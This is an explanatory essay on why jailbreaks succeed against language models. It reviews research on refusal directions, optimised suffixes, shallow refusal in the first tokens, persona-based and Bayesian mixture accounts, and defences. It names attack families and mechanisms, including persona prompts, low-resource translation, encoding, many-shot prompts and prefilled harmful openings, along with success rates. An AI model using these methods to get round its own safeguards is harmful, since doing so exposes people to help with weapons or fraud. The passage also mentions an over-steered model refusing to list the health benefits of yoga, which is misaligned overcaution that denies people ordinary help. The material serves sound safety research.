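# How jailbreaks work: disabling refusal or changing the model's whole context

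## What refusal training does and what a jailbreak changes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or break-ins. Jailbreaks have circulated since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and users have kept finding new ones as developers patch the known ones.

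Jailbreaks work, but researchers disagree about what they change inside the model. The answer matters in practice because a developer who thinks a jailbreak switches off one narrow mechanism will try to protect that mechanism, whereas the problem is larger if the jailbreak changes how the model interprets the whole conversation.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the opening of a document (a book, a news article, a piece of code, a forum thread) and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to make the actual next token more probable. Over an enormous body of text, this puts a great deal of knowledge into the weights, including chemistry and computer security. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The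 Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked multiplication takes arithmetic, and that continuing a story takes some model of what its characters want.

This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name and then continued with text about state governors, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of the two terms and stopped.

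That further training is called post-training, and two of its steps teach refusal. In the first, fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but only on example dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant responds well. Some of these dialogues pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. In the second, reinforcement learning, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. As Lambert explains, fine-tuning teaches one particular answer token by token, while reinforcement learning uses scores for whole responses and also makes bad ones less likely. If a refusal scores higher than a recipe for poison,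 similar refusals become more likely.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes traditional refusal training as teaching the model to either comply fully or decline, depending on the prompt. This approach fails easily when a user conceals the purpose of a request, and it works poorly in biology or cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless and a detailed one dangerous. The paper proposes rewarding the model for the safety of its response instead. Both methods train what the model should say and leave the knowledge it gained in pretraining in place.

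The most important fact about refusal training for understanding jailbreaks is that it teaches a model when to withhold knowledge without deleting that knowledge. This is consistent with Lambert's broader argument that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. A second version of OLMoE, a small open model, went from 35 to 48 on an average of popular benchmarks when its developers changed only the post-training. Lambert now expects this account to hold only for lighter training recipes, since leading developers are using more and more computing power for reinforcement learning. That qualification concerns what post-training can add, so it is no reason to think that refusal training removes knowledge.

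*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts safety methods by what they modify: refusal training modifies a model's outputs, unlearning targets the knowledge in its weights, and filtering changes the data before training begins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes a filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained three models of 6.9 billion weights each on differently filtered versions of a 550-billion-token dataset, removing text that served as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The filtered models never acquired that knowledge, and hostile fine-tuning could not easily bring it out. Unlearning, by contrast, may suppress a behaviour while the knowledge survives.

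Deleting hazardous knowledge from a model has a drawback. The experiments in *Mark, Don't Erase* varied how much of a hazardous subject a model retained, and refusal became more selective as the model retained more. This makes sense because telling a poisoner's question from a pharmacist's takes some knowledge of poisons. Good refusals therefore draw on knowledge that a jailbreak can also reach.

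### What counts as a jailbreak

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early definition of a jailbreak that is still useful. The attacker takes a prompt that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid, and submits a modified version. The attack succeeds if the model gives an answer that is on topic for the original prompt. The attacker can only type into the chat and cannot access the weights or the developer's standing instructions. Wei and colleagues did not grade answers for accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as a success. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which changing the wording around a constant harmful intent changes the model's answer when it should not. Both definitions leave out weight-level interventions, such as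 retraining a downloadable model until it stops refusing.

Jailbreaks come in several families. Some use persona and fiction, asking the model to play a character without scruples or continue a story whose plot includes the harmful material. Persuasion keeps the model in its ordinary assistant role but gives it a false reason to help, such as an invented emergency or professional need. Rewording changes how the request is phrased, through synonyms, a different tense or a translation. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that translating requests into languages with little training data got past the safeguards of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Encoding goes further and puts the request into a cipher or an unusual file format that the model can still interpret.

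Optimised suffixes are strings, often gibberish to a human reader, that an automated search finds by trying many candidates and keeping those that make a harmful answer more likely. Long-context jailbreaks fill the conversation with examples of an assistant complying, or escalate slowly over many turns. Attackers also combine different types of jailbreak, and use language models to rewrite failed attempts based on the target's replies.

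Jailbreaks vary so much that they probably don't all work the same way. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that they act on several stages of a model's decision rather than sharing a single loophole. But it bases this on how attacks and models behave, and quite different prompts could still produce the same change inside a model.

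### Three explanations

Imagine a shop assistant whose employer has one firm rule: no refund without a receipt. A customer with no receipt leaves with a refund.

On the **targeted view**, the assistant knew the rule and saw that there was no receipt, but the rule failed to take effect this time. The rest of the assistant's work went on as normal. Similarly, on this view, a jailbreak disables a language model's refusal and leaves its other processing largely unchanged. Experiments support this view by showing that researchers can switch refusal on and off by changing a single "refusal direction" in a model's internal activity. If refusal depends on something that narrow, a prompt can defeat it without disturbing much else.

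On the **holistic view**, a jailbreak is like a customer convincing a shop assistant that today is a rehearsal for a training film whose script calls for a generous shopkeeper. The shop assistant gives the refund, but might also hand out free gifts, make up prices and treat everyone who comes in differently. This view of models draws on Marks and colleagues, who argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Refusing harmful requests is then one of that character's traits. A prompt that brings on another persona, or places the Assistant in a different situation, removes the refusal along with many other traits. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

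On the **coverage view**, a jailbreak works by putting a request in a form that safety training didn't cover. Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so the model can still understand and follow the request. The model is like a shop assistant who was taught a rule only for customers at the counter and then receives a request by post. The jailbreak leaves both the refusal training and the model's wider context unchanged. Wei and colleagues first stated this idea carefully, calling it "mismatched generalisation", alongside a second cause, a conflict between the model's training objectives.

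"Targeted", "holistic" and "coverage" are informal labels for views that overlap. An exchange on an internet forum shows how hard it is to separate them by argument alone. The post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues for the coverage view, that models learned narrow cues that produce refusals on familiar prompts but fail on unfamiliar ones. A commenter replies that many jailbreaks replace the assistant with another persona, leaving the assistant's own values untouched, and that others deceive the assistant with a false story. Both writers reason from the same well-known examples, in which they can see only a prompt and a harmful answer, and any of the explanations would fit those.

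### Looking inside the model

Researchers therefore compare what happens inside the model with and without a jailbreak. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers called the token's activation. Many concepts appear to correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations along which the concept grows stronger or weaker.

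The most common way to find a direction is the difference-of-means method. The researcher runs two sets of prompts through the model, one with the property of interest and one without it, averages the activations of each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the method back to work that used single pairs of contrasting prompts. Averaging over many examples gives a more robust result than using a single pair.

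Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Three requests that it refuses give (4, 5), (5, 3) and (3, 4), with a mean of (4, 4). Three that it answers give (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, −1), with a mean of (1, 0). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). We score an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The refused requests score 5.6 on average and the answered ones 0.6. A new harmful request with the activation (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, which is much closer to the average for refused requests.

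So far this is only a correlation. Steering tests whether the direction affects refusal. The researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction while the model runs and watches the output. Subtracting (3, 4) from the new request's activation leaves (1, −1), which scores −0.2 along the refusal direction. The score along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the refusal direction, stays at 1.4. If the model now answers where it used to refuse, the direction has a causal role in refusal.

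The targeted and holistic views predict different changes in this sideways score. A jailbreak that moved the activation from (4, 3) to (1, −1) would fit the targeted view, since only the refusal score fell. One that moved it to (−2, 3) would also lower the refusal score, to 1.2, but it would change the sideways score from 1.4 to −3.4, which is closer to what the holistic view predicts. If the coverage view is right, an encoded request may have a low refusal score because training never taught the model to raise it for requests in that form. A low refusal score is therefore compatible with all three views. Sideways movement alone doesn't establish the holistic view either, because any change of wording in a real model moves thousands of other numbers. The movement would also have to alter the model's behaviour.

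Researchers in the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes used these tools to study personas. They prompted three openly available models to play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activations for the other characters from the average for the Assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Steering the models towards the Assistant end made them resist role-play prompts more. When the researchers steered them away from it, some models took on new identities completely, inventing human backstories and years of work experience.

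Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several structures involved, and that a successful intervention can disturb several features at once. A direction found on one set of prompts may also fail on another, and some concepts are not represented linearly.

### Four tests

The explanations predict different results in four places.

Under the targeted view, a model's internal signs that a request is harmful should survive a successful jailbreak. Under the holistic view, the jailbreak should often change how the model represents the request itself, at least when the new setting makes the request seem innocent. The coverage view is compatible with either result, since a model might fail to detect harm in an unfamiliar format, or detect it without having learned to refuse in that format.

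**Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism.** If different jailbreaks exploit the same weak point, that would favour the view that they target refusal specifically. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) extract a vector from one class of jailbreak and use it to counteract jailbreaks. The more classes the vector works against, the more those classes have in common. If jailbreaks exploited separate gaps in training, there would be less reason to expect a vector from one class to work against others.

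A jailbreak that only disables refusal should leave the model's accuracy, tone and behaviour on unrelated questions about the same, while one that changes the model's persona or situation should affect all three. On the coverage view, little else should change apart from the side effects of an odd format.

Strengthening the refusal mechanism should help most against jailbreaks if the targeted view is right, while keeping the model in its Assistant persona should help most if the holistic view is right. On the coverage view, safety training should include a wider range of prompts. An external guardrail, such as a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs, does not depend on the model's decision to refuse, so a prompt that stops the model from refusing still has to get past the guardrail.

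## The view that jailbreaks switch off refusal

The targeted view gets most of its support from experiments that leave the prompt alone and change the model's activations instead.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran the best-known of these experiments on 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They applied the difference-of-means method to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Chat software adds a few fixed template tokens after each user message to mark where the answer begins. The researchers took their averages at these tokens, when the model has processed the whole request but not yet written anything. This gave one candidate direction for each combination of layer and token. For each model, they kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate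 set of instructions while least disturbing other behaviour.

Suppressing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports both effects in Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

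The intervention barely changed the models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that these results do not come from simply breaking the models. Accuracy did fall on a test of common misconceptions. A preliminary check found no change in the models' chat personality. Refusal therefore seems separable from both ability and persona, at least when researchers intervene directly.

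It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for its effect when they add or suppress it, but they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. This matters because a jailbreak that hides the harm in a request is different from one that leaves the harm visible and blocks the refusal.

### What optimised suffixes do

Arditi and colleagues also examined a real jailbreak, an optimised suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions on their own, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active for the plain instructions and stayed active with the random string. With the optimised suffix, its activation fell to about the level seen with harmless requests.

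They traced part of the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction. When the suffix was added, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed less to refusal.

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) takes this to mean that suffixes have "the same mechanistic effect" as suppressing the direction inside the model. One suffix on one small model is weak evidence for such a general claim, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Two later studies provide much stronger evidence for it.

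Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests that the search had not tuned them for. For each suffix and request, they measured how far the suffix lowered the refusal score (the "push") and how far it moved the activation at right angles to the refusal direction (the "sideways shift"). In the two-number example from the previous section, moving from (4, 3) to (−2, 3) gives a push of 3.6 and a sideways shift of 4.8.

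The push predicted success far better than the sideways shift. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of a successful jailbreak by about 21, while an equally unusual sideways shift multiplied them by about 1.3. In Llama 3.2 1B, the difference was smaller, with multipliers of roughly 2.9 and 1.7. In the other two models, after controlling for the push, a larger sideways shift went with lower odds, by about a quarter in Llama 2 and more than half in Vicuna.

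This is the best systematic evidence for the targeted view, but it is mostly correlational. When Ball, Hasrati and colleagues altered the search to favour suffixes with a larger push, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. Favouring a larger sideways shift also helped, raising the rate from about 1.5% to 2.7% in a smaller sample, which the targeted view does not obviously predict.

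Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested causes more directly. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B and blocked information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens just before the answer, and almost all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on later tokens only occasionally made a difference. They also copied the attention output at those template tokens from successful jailbreaks into failed attempts at the same request, and most of those attempts then succeeded. So these suffixes act at the same place where Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction.

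However, the suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to those tokens as the other kinds of added text that Ben-Tov and colleagues tried, including a handwritten jailbreak. A persuasive story or a role-play may therefore not work the way a gibberish suffix does.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

If refusal depends on the model's state just before it answers, it may also depend heavily on how the answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

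A model assigns a probability to a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose that, before safety training, a model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.7 and, once it has begun, completes it with probability 0.9. It then gives the full answer with probability 0.63. Safety training can cut the probability of beginning to 0.001 but leave the probability of completing at 0.9. The model will then look safe in ordinary testing because it very rarely begins a harmful answer, but if something gets it past the opening, it will still usually finish.

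Qi and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure dropped to 2.1%. The model had already learned in pretraining how text continues after an apology, so safety training could achieve a great deal just by making the apology likely.

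They then compared the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions throughout harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and were much closer after that. Accordingly, the safety-trained Llama-2 refused almost everything when asked directly, but produced harmful content in 42% of cases when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when they supplied forty.

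Training might have this result because people who write example refusals don't normally begin with part of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would come after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Under its assumptions, each training update acts mainly on the early tokens and leaves the later ones close to the base model, which makes the next update act mainly on the early tokens too.

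Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on responses that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. When the first forty tokens of a harmful response were supplied, harmful completions fell from 57% to 4.5%. The success rate of attacks using optimised suffixes fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests, and the model's general helpfulness declined only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the effect further into the response by training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

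Shallow training would make refusal easy to dislodge, which fits the targeted view. But the opening words of a response don't fully determine whether the model complies. Even when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an agreeable opening, cutting the suffix off from the template tokens still made most of the jailbreaks fail, so the suffix did more than make the model begin with "Sure". *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the model opened with a refusal and complied anyway.

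The finding also fits the coverage view, because ordinary safety training lacks responses that start badly and then recover, and the deeper training worked by adding them.

### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

Shallow refusal leaves in place a strong competing tendency, learned in pretraining, to continue whatever text the model is given. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this competition among the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by studying a jailbreak that exploits the tendency to continue.

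A few heads in the middle and later layers mattered most. Deng and colleagues silenced these one at a time. They called a head a safety head if silencing it made the jailbreak succeed more often, and a continuation head if silencing it made the jailbreak succeed less often. The jailbreak normally succeeded against Llama-2 58% of the time on 100 malicious requests. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold reduced this to 16%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

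They also built a defence that strengthens safety heads relative to continuation heads as the model writes. It reduced the jailbreak success rate on the same requests from 58% to 10%. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 53%, so the choice of heads mattered.

The safety heads had different functions in the two models, although the results look like a competition between refusing and continuing that the jailbreak shifts toward continuing. Deng and colleagues separated spotting harm from refusing by asking each model to give an accepting reply to harmful requests and a refusing reply to harmless ones. Without its safety heads, Llama-2 identified 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89%. Removing Qwen's safety heads left its score at 97.1%, but amplifying them fivefold lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused when the task called for acceptance.

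In Qwen, the safety heads seem to carry out refusal, which fits the targeted view. In Llama-2, they help the model recognise harm, so a jailbreak that overpowers them might affect more than refusal. Deng and colleagues studied two older models of modest size and one type of jailbreak, leaving role-play and suffixes to future work.

### More than one way to refuse

Even the original experiment gave a hint that refusal does not depend entirely on a single direction. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its developer's standing instructions, but to only 22.6% with them. So with the instructions, the model could often refuse without the direction. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Arditi and colleagues found that the content of the instructions did not fully explain the difference, and suggested that the two model families may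 respond differently to standing instructions in general.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions. They started with a random direction instead of averaging activations, and repeatedly adjusted it until it met three goals: suppressing it produced answers to harmful requests, adding it produced refusals of harmless ones, and suppressing it on harmless requests left the answers unchanged.

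This revealed whole regions of refusal directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues call cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which no weight is negative. They found cones with up to five basic directions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of basic directions grew.

Several refusal directions may still belong to one mechanism. Two directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore count two directions as independent only if suppressing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of these together produced more harmful answers, and suppressing four produced more than suppressing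 the original refusal direction alone.

Suffixes optimised to weaken one of the independent directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This supports the targeted view in one respect, because it shows another way a prompt could attack refusal specifically. It also means that a low score on the original direction is not the only possible sign of such an attack.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile a single refusal direction with many. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including declining dangerous requests, asking for missing information and admitting that a task is beyond the model. The directions differed considerably, some being almost at right angles. But adding any of them made the model refuse more of everything, harmful or not, and the results differed mainly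 in the style of the refusal.

Suppression had a less uniform effect. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. So a model can stop refusing on safety grounds and still decline some requests for other reasons.

Developers might be able to use this redundancy. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to refuse through several directions, so that losing one doesn't disable the rest. The researchers found ten directions while training Llama 3 8B, and three of them, each added alone, reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 10%.

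### Refusal signals earlier in the prompt

All of this work focuses on the moment before the model answers. To find where refusal comes from, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, built pairs of prompts that differed by about a word, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. They then copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, one position and a few layers at a time, and recorded which copies made the model refuse the harmless question.

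Across 40 pairs, the strongest effect came from the middle layers, at the tokens immediately after the harmful word. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory.

The models in these studies process text in one direction, so each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix at the end of a request therefore cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens, including the early signal there. It can only change what happens afterwards.

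To test this, Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO, which looks for the pattern in a model's activations. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after filtering out jailbreaks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of prompts on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. At that threshold, it caught 85% to 97% of prompts with optimised suffixes, depending on the model, and at least 98.8% of AutoDAN jailbreaks, which are machine-generated but written in ordinary language.

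The signal is brief and local. Averaging over the whole prompt instead of using the peak reduced detection of AutoDAN jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B from 100% to zero.

Hu and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks suppress the expression of refusal without removing the intent behind it. This is close to the targeted view, but the detector can't distinguish an intention to refuse from a representation of something dangerous. Copying the activation for "bomb" into a question about cake could trigger a refusal simply because the model now processes a question about bombs. The results show that information relevant to refusal survives these jailbreaks, and that information may be recognition of harm. Hu and colleagues also warn that an encoded request may never trigger the signal if the model fails to decode it.

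### From sufficient cause to explanation

These experiments show that a model complies when researchers suppress refusal, but they do not show that a given jailbreak prompt works by suppressing it. Similarly, cutting a burglar alarm's wires will keep it silent, but if the alarm stays silent during a burglary, the wires may not have been cut. The burglar may have known the code or come in through a window that had no sensor.

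A low refusal score during a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the jailbreak switched off refusal, since a prompt that makes a request seem harmless would also lower the score.

A more informative test would restore exactly what the jailbreak removed and check whether refusal returns. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out such a test. It compares the gap between harmful and harmless requests with and without a role-play wrapper, then adds back the difference when the model is about to answer a wrapped harmful request. The amount added matters because enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse to discuss yoga, so a refusal after adding that much would be little evidence of why the role-play had worked.

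The experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues come closest to closing the gap for optimised suffixes, because the model refused when they interrupted the suffix's own influence. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that a persona jailbreak lowered the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B, but that jailbreaks made by repeatedly rewriting a request left it active and lowered a separate harmfulness signal instead. The view that every jailbreak switches off the refusal direction cannot account for these rewritten requests.

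Finding a mechanism for refusal does not show that the rest of a model's safety works the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that refusal may be modular in some models even if safety as a whole is not a filter added at the end. The targeted view is therefore best supported for optimised suffixes in small and medium-sized open models. Extending it to persuasion and role-play requires separate evidence.

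### What the view predicts

These experiments make the targeted view's predictions on the four tests more specific. Under this view, signs that a request is harmful should remain in the model's activations during a jailbreak. Suffixes are an easy test of this because they come after the request and cannot alter the activations there. Role-play and false explanations often come before the request, so they could change how the model represents it. If the signs of harm remain with those prompts too, that would support the view much more strongly.

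If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a persona prompt and a gibberish suffix should weaken the same refusal signal, and restoring that signal should bring refusal back in both cases. But researchers have found independent refusal directions, so two jailbreaks could disable different directions and still both act specifically on refusal. Failing to find a common signal would therefore count against the simple version of the view, in which all jailbreaks weaken one signal, but not against every version.

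If jailbreaks switch off refusal, their side effects should be similar to those seen in the models with suppressed refusal. A jailbroken model should perform about as well as those models. It should also still ask for missing information and admit when it cannot do something, because Joad and colleagues found that much of this behaviour survived the loss of safety refusal.

Deeper refusal training, extra refusal directions and stronger safety heads should all help against persona and persuasion jailbreaks as well as suffixes.

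## The view that jailbreaks change the whole context

Most handwritten jailbreaks, unlike gibberish suffixes, describe who is talking, to whom and for what purpose. The holistic view holds that they work because they give the model this context.

### Refusal as one character's habit

To continue a document well, a base model has to infer what kind of document it is. For example, a half-finished sentence about a lock should end differently in a burglar's memoir than in a locksmith's manual. Marks and colleagues point out that researchers could make a rudimentary assistant from a base model with no further training. In one case, researchers put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, and the model continued in the same way.

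So context alone can produce an assistant. Post-training makes that assistant the default character, along with its habit of refusing, but on the holistic view the model still uses the context to determine which character speaks next. A jailbreak supplies a context in which a different character would plausibly answer or the usual Assistant would have good reason to help.

Some of the best evidence that models learn in terms of characters comes from training. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the model began to say it wanted to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain both results by the sort of person who would write the code. Someone who adds security holes unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is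 following instructions. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this wider misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

These interventions change the model's weights, so they don't show how a prompt works. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy. Training data could move a model along these directions, and so could instructions and examples in the conversation. Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may detect concepts left over from pretraining more easily than concepts that post-training creates, which would make the persona account look better supported than it is.

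### The mixture model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They treat a model as a probability distribution over texts and write it as a weighted sum of two others:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the badly behaved component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the badly behaved component (its weight divided by the other's) become:

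odds after the prompt = odds before × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is large when a prompt is much more likely in text from a badly behaved speaker than in text from a well-behaved one. Such a prompt makes the model's next answer more like answers drawn from P₋.

Suppose the odds of the badly behaved component, P₋, against P₊ start at 1 to 999, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After five sentences, the odds are 32 to 999, so P₋ has a weight of only 3%. After ten sentences, they are 1,024 to 999, or about even. After fifteen, the weight is 97%. The model would seem safe for a while and then change over a few sentences.

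Better safety training helps less than one might hope. If the odds start at one to a million, the attacker in this example needs only ten more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Under their assumptions, however small α is, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋, and this length is enough:

sentences needed = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

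Here ε is how close the attacker wants to get to the behaviour of P₋. Each new sentence written by P₋ adds at least β, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio in favour of P₋. In the example, each sentence adds log 2, or about 0.7.

The model's own replies also count as evidence. The well-behaved component is more likely to produce a refusal, so a refusal in the conversation shifts the odds back toward that component. If a refusal were eight times as likely under P₊, it would cancel three of the attacker's sentences in the example. Wolf and colleagues show that their guarantee therefore requires more text from the attacker in a conversation than in a single prompt. Safety instructions from the developer also delay the change, roughly in proportion to their length.

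They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it to stand in for P₋. Then they gave the original model longer and longer passages written by the copy. They estimated from how the two models' predictions converged that the original would become disagreeable after about three sentences, and it did so at about that point. Plausible values of β ranged from 5 to 20 across the Llama models and behaviours they examined. Even a β of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150 per sentence, so real prompts may need far fewer sentences than the example.

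Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the safety-trained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

### Testing the assumptions

Writing a model as a sum of two parts assumes almost nothing, since anyone can split a probability distribution that way. The theorem depends on two further assumptions, neither of which is obviously true of a real model: that the parts stay distinct however long the prompt becomes, and that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt.

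The worked example also assumes that the tenth sentence counts for as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that it doesn't. They showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 questionnaire answers from a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. The results followed an S-shaped curve, with a slow start and then a sudden rise, but each extra answer added less evidence than the one before. Their formula is:

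log odds = b + a × m + γ × Nᵏ

N is the number of example answers, b sets the starting odds, and m is the strength of any steering towards the persona. The constant a sets how much the steering counts, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent k is below 1, so later examples count for less than earlier ones. If k were one half, the change would still be sudden, but the attacker in the worked example would need 100 sentences to reach even odds instead of ten.

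This formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths that were not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. In the formula, steering changes the starting odds, so pushing the activations towards a persona has the same effect as if that persona had been more likely from the start. Prompting and steering would then be two ways to change the same quantity. The main limitation is scale, since Bigelow and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They also used mostly yes-or-no questions and fitted the formula to averages over many prompts.

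The mixture model also assumes that safety training lowers the weight of bad behaviour but leaves the behaviour itself intact. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The post-trained model started with lower odds of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought that behaviour back. Many-shot jailbreaks, which use a long prompt containing many examples, are therefore the kind that most resembles accumulating evidence.

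In their experiments on small models trained on artificial data, modest amounts of fine-tuning mostly changed the starting weights. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another, also changed what the model had learned about each task. Describing training as a change of weights may therefore be more accurate for some methods than for others.

Arora and colleagues also found that curves not based on Bayesian reasoning fit just as well. On seven real models, the average error was 0.163 for their Bayesian formula and 0.160 for an ordinary logistic curve. They conclude that models may behave in a roughly Bayesian way, but don't claim to have proved that models are Bayesian.

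A more serious problem with using the mixture model to argue for the holistic view is that the mathematics doesn't specify how the components differ. If P₋ and P₊ are identical except that P₊ refuses harmful requests, then moving weight from P₊ to P₋ is the same as switching off refusal, and the mixture model describes the targeted view equally well. The holistic view requires components that differ in many traits at once, as two characters do, and only experiments on the language models themselves can establish such a difference.

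### Who the model takes the user to be

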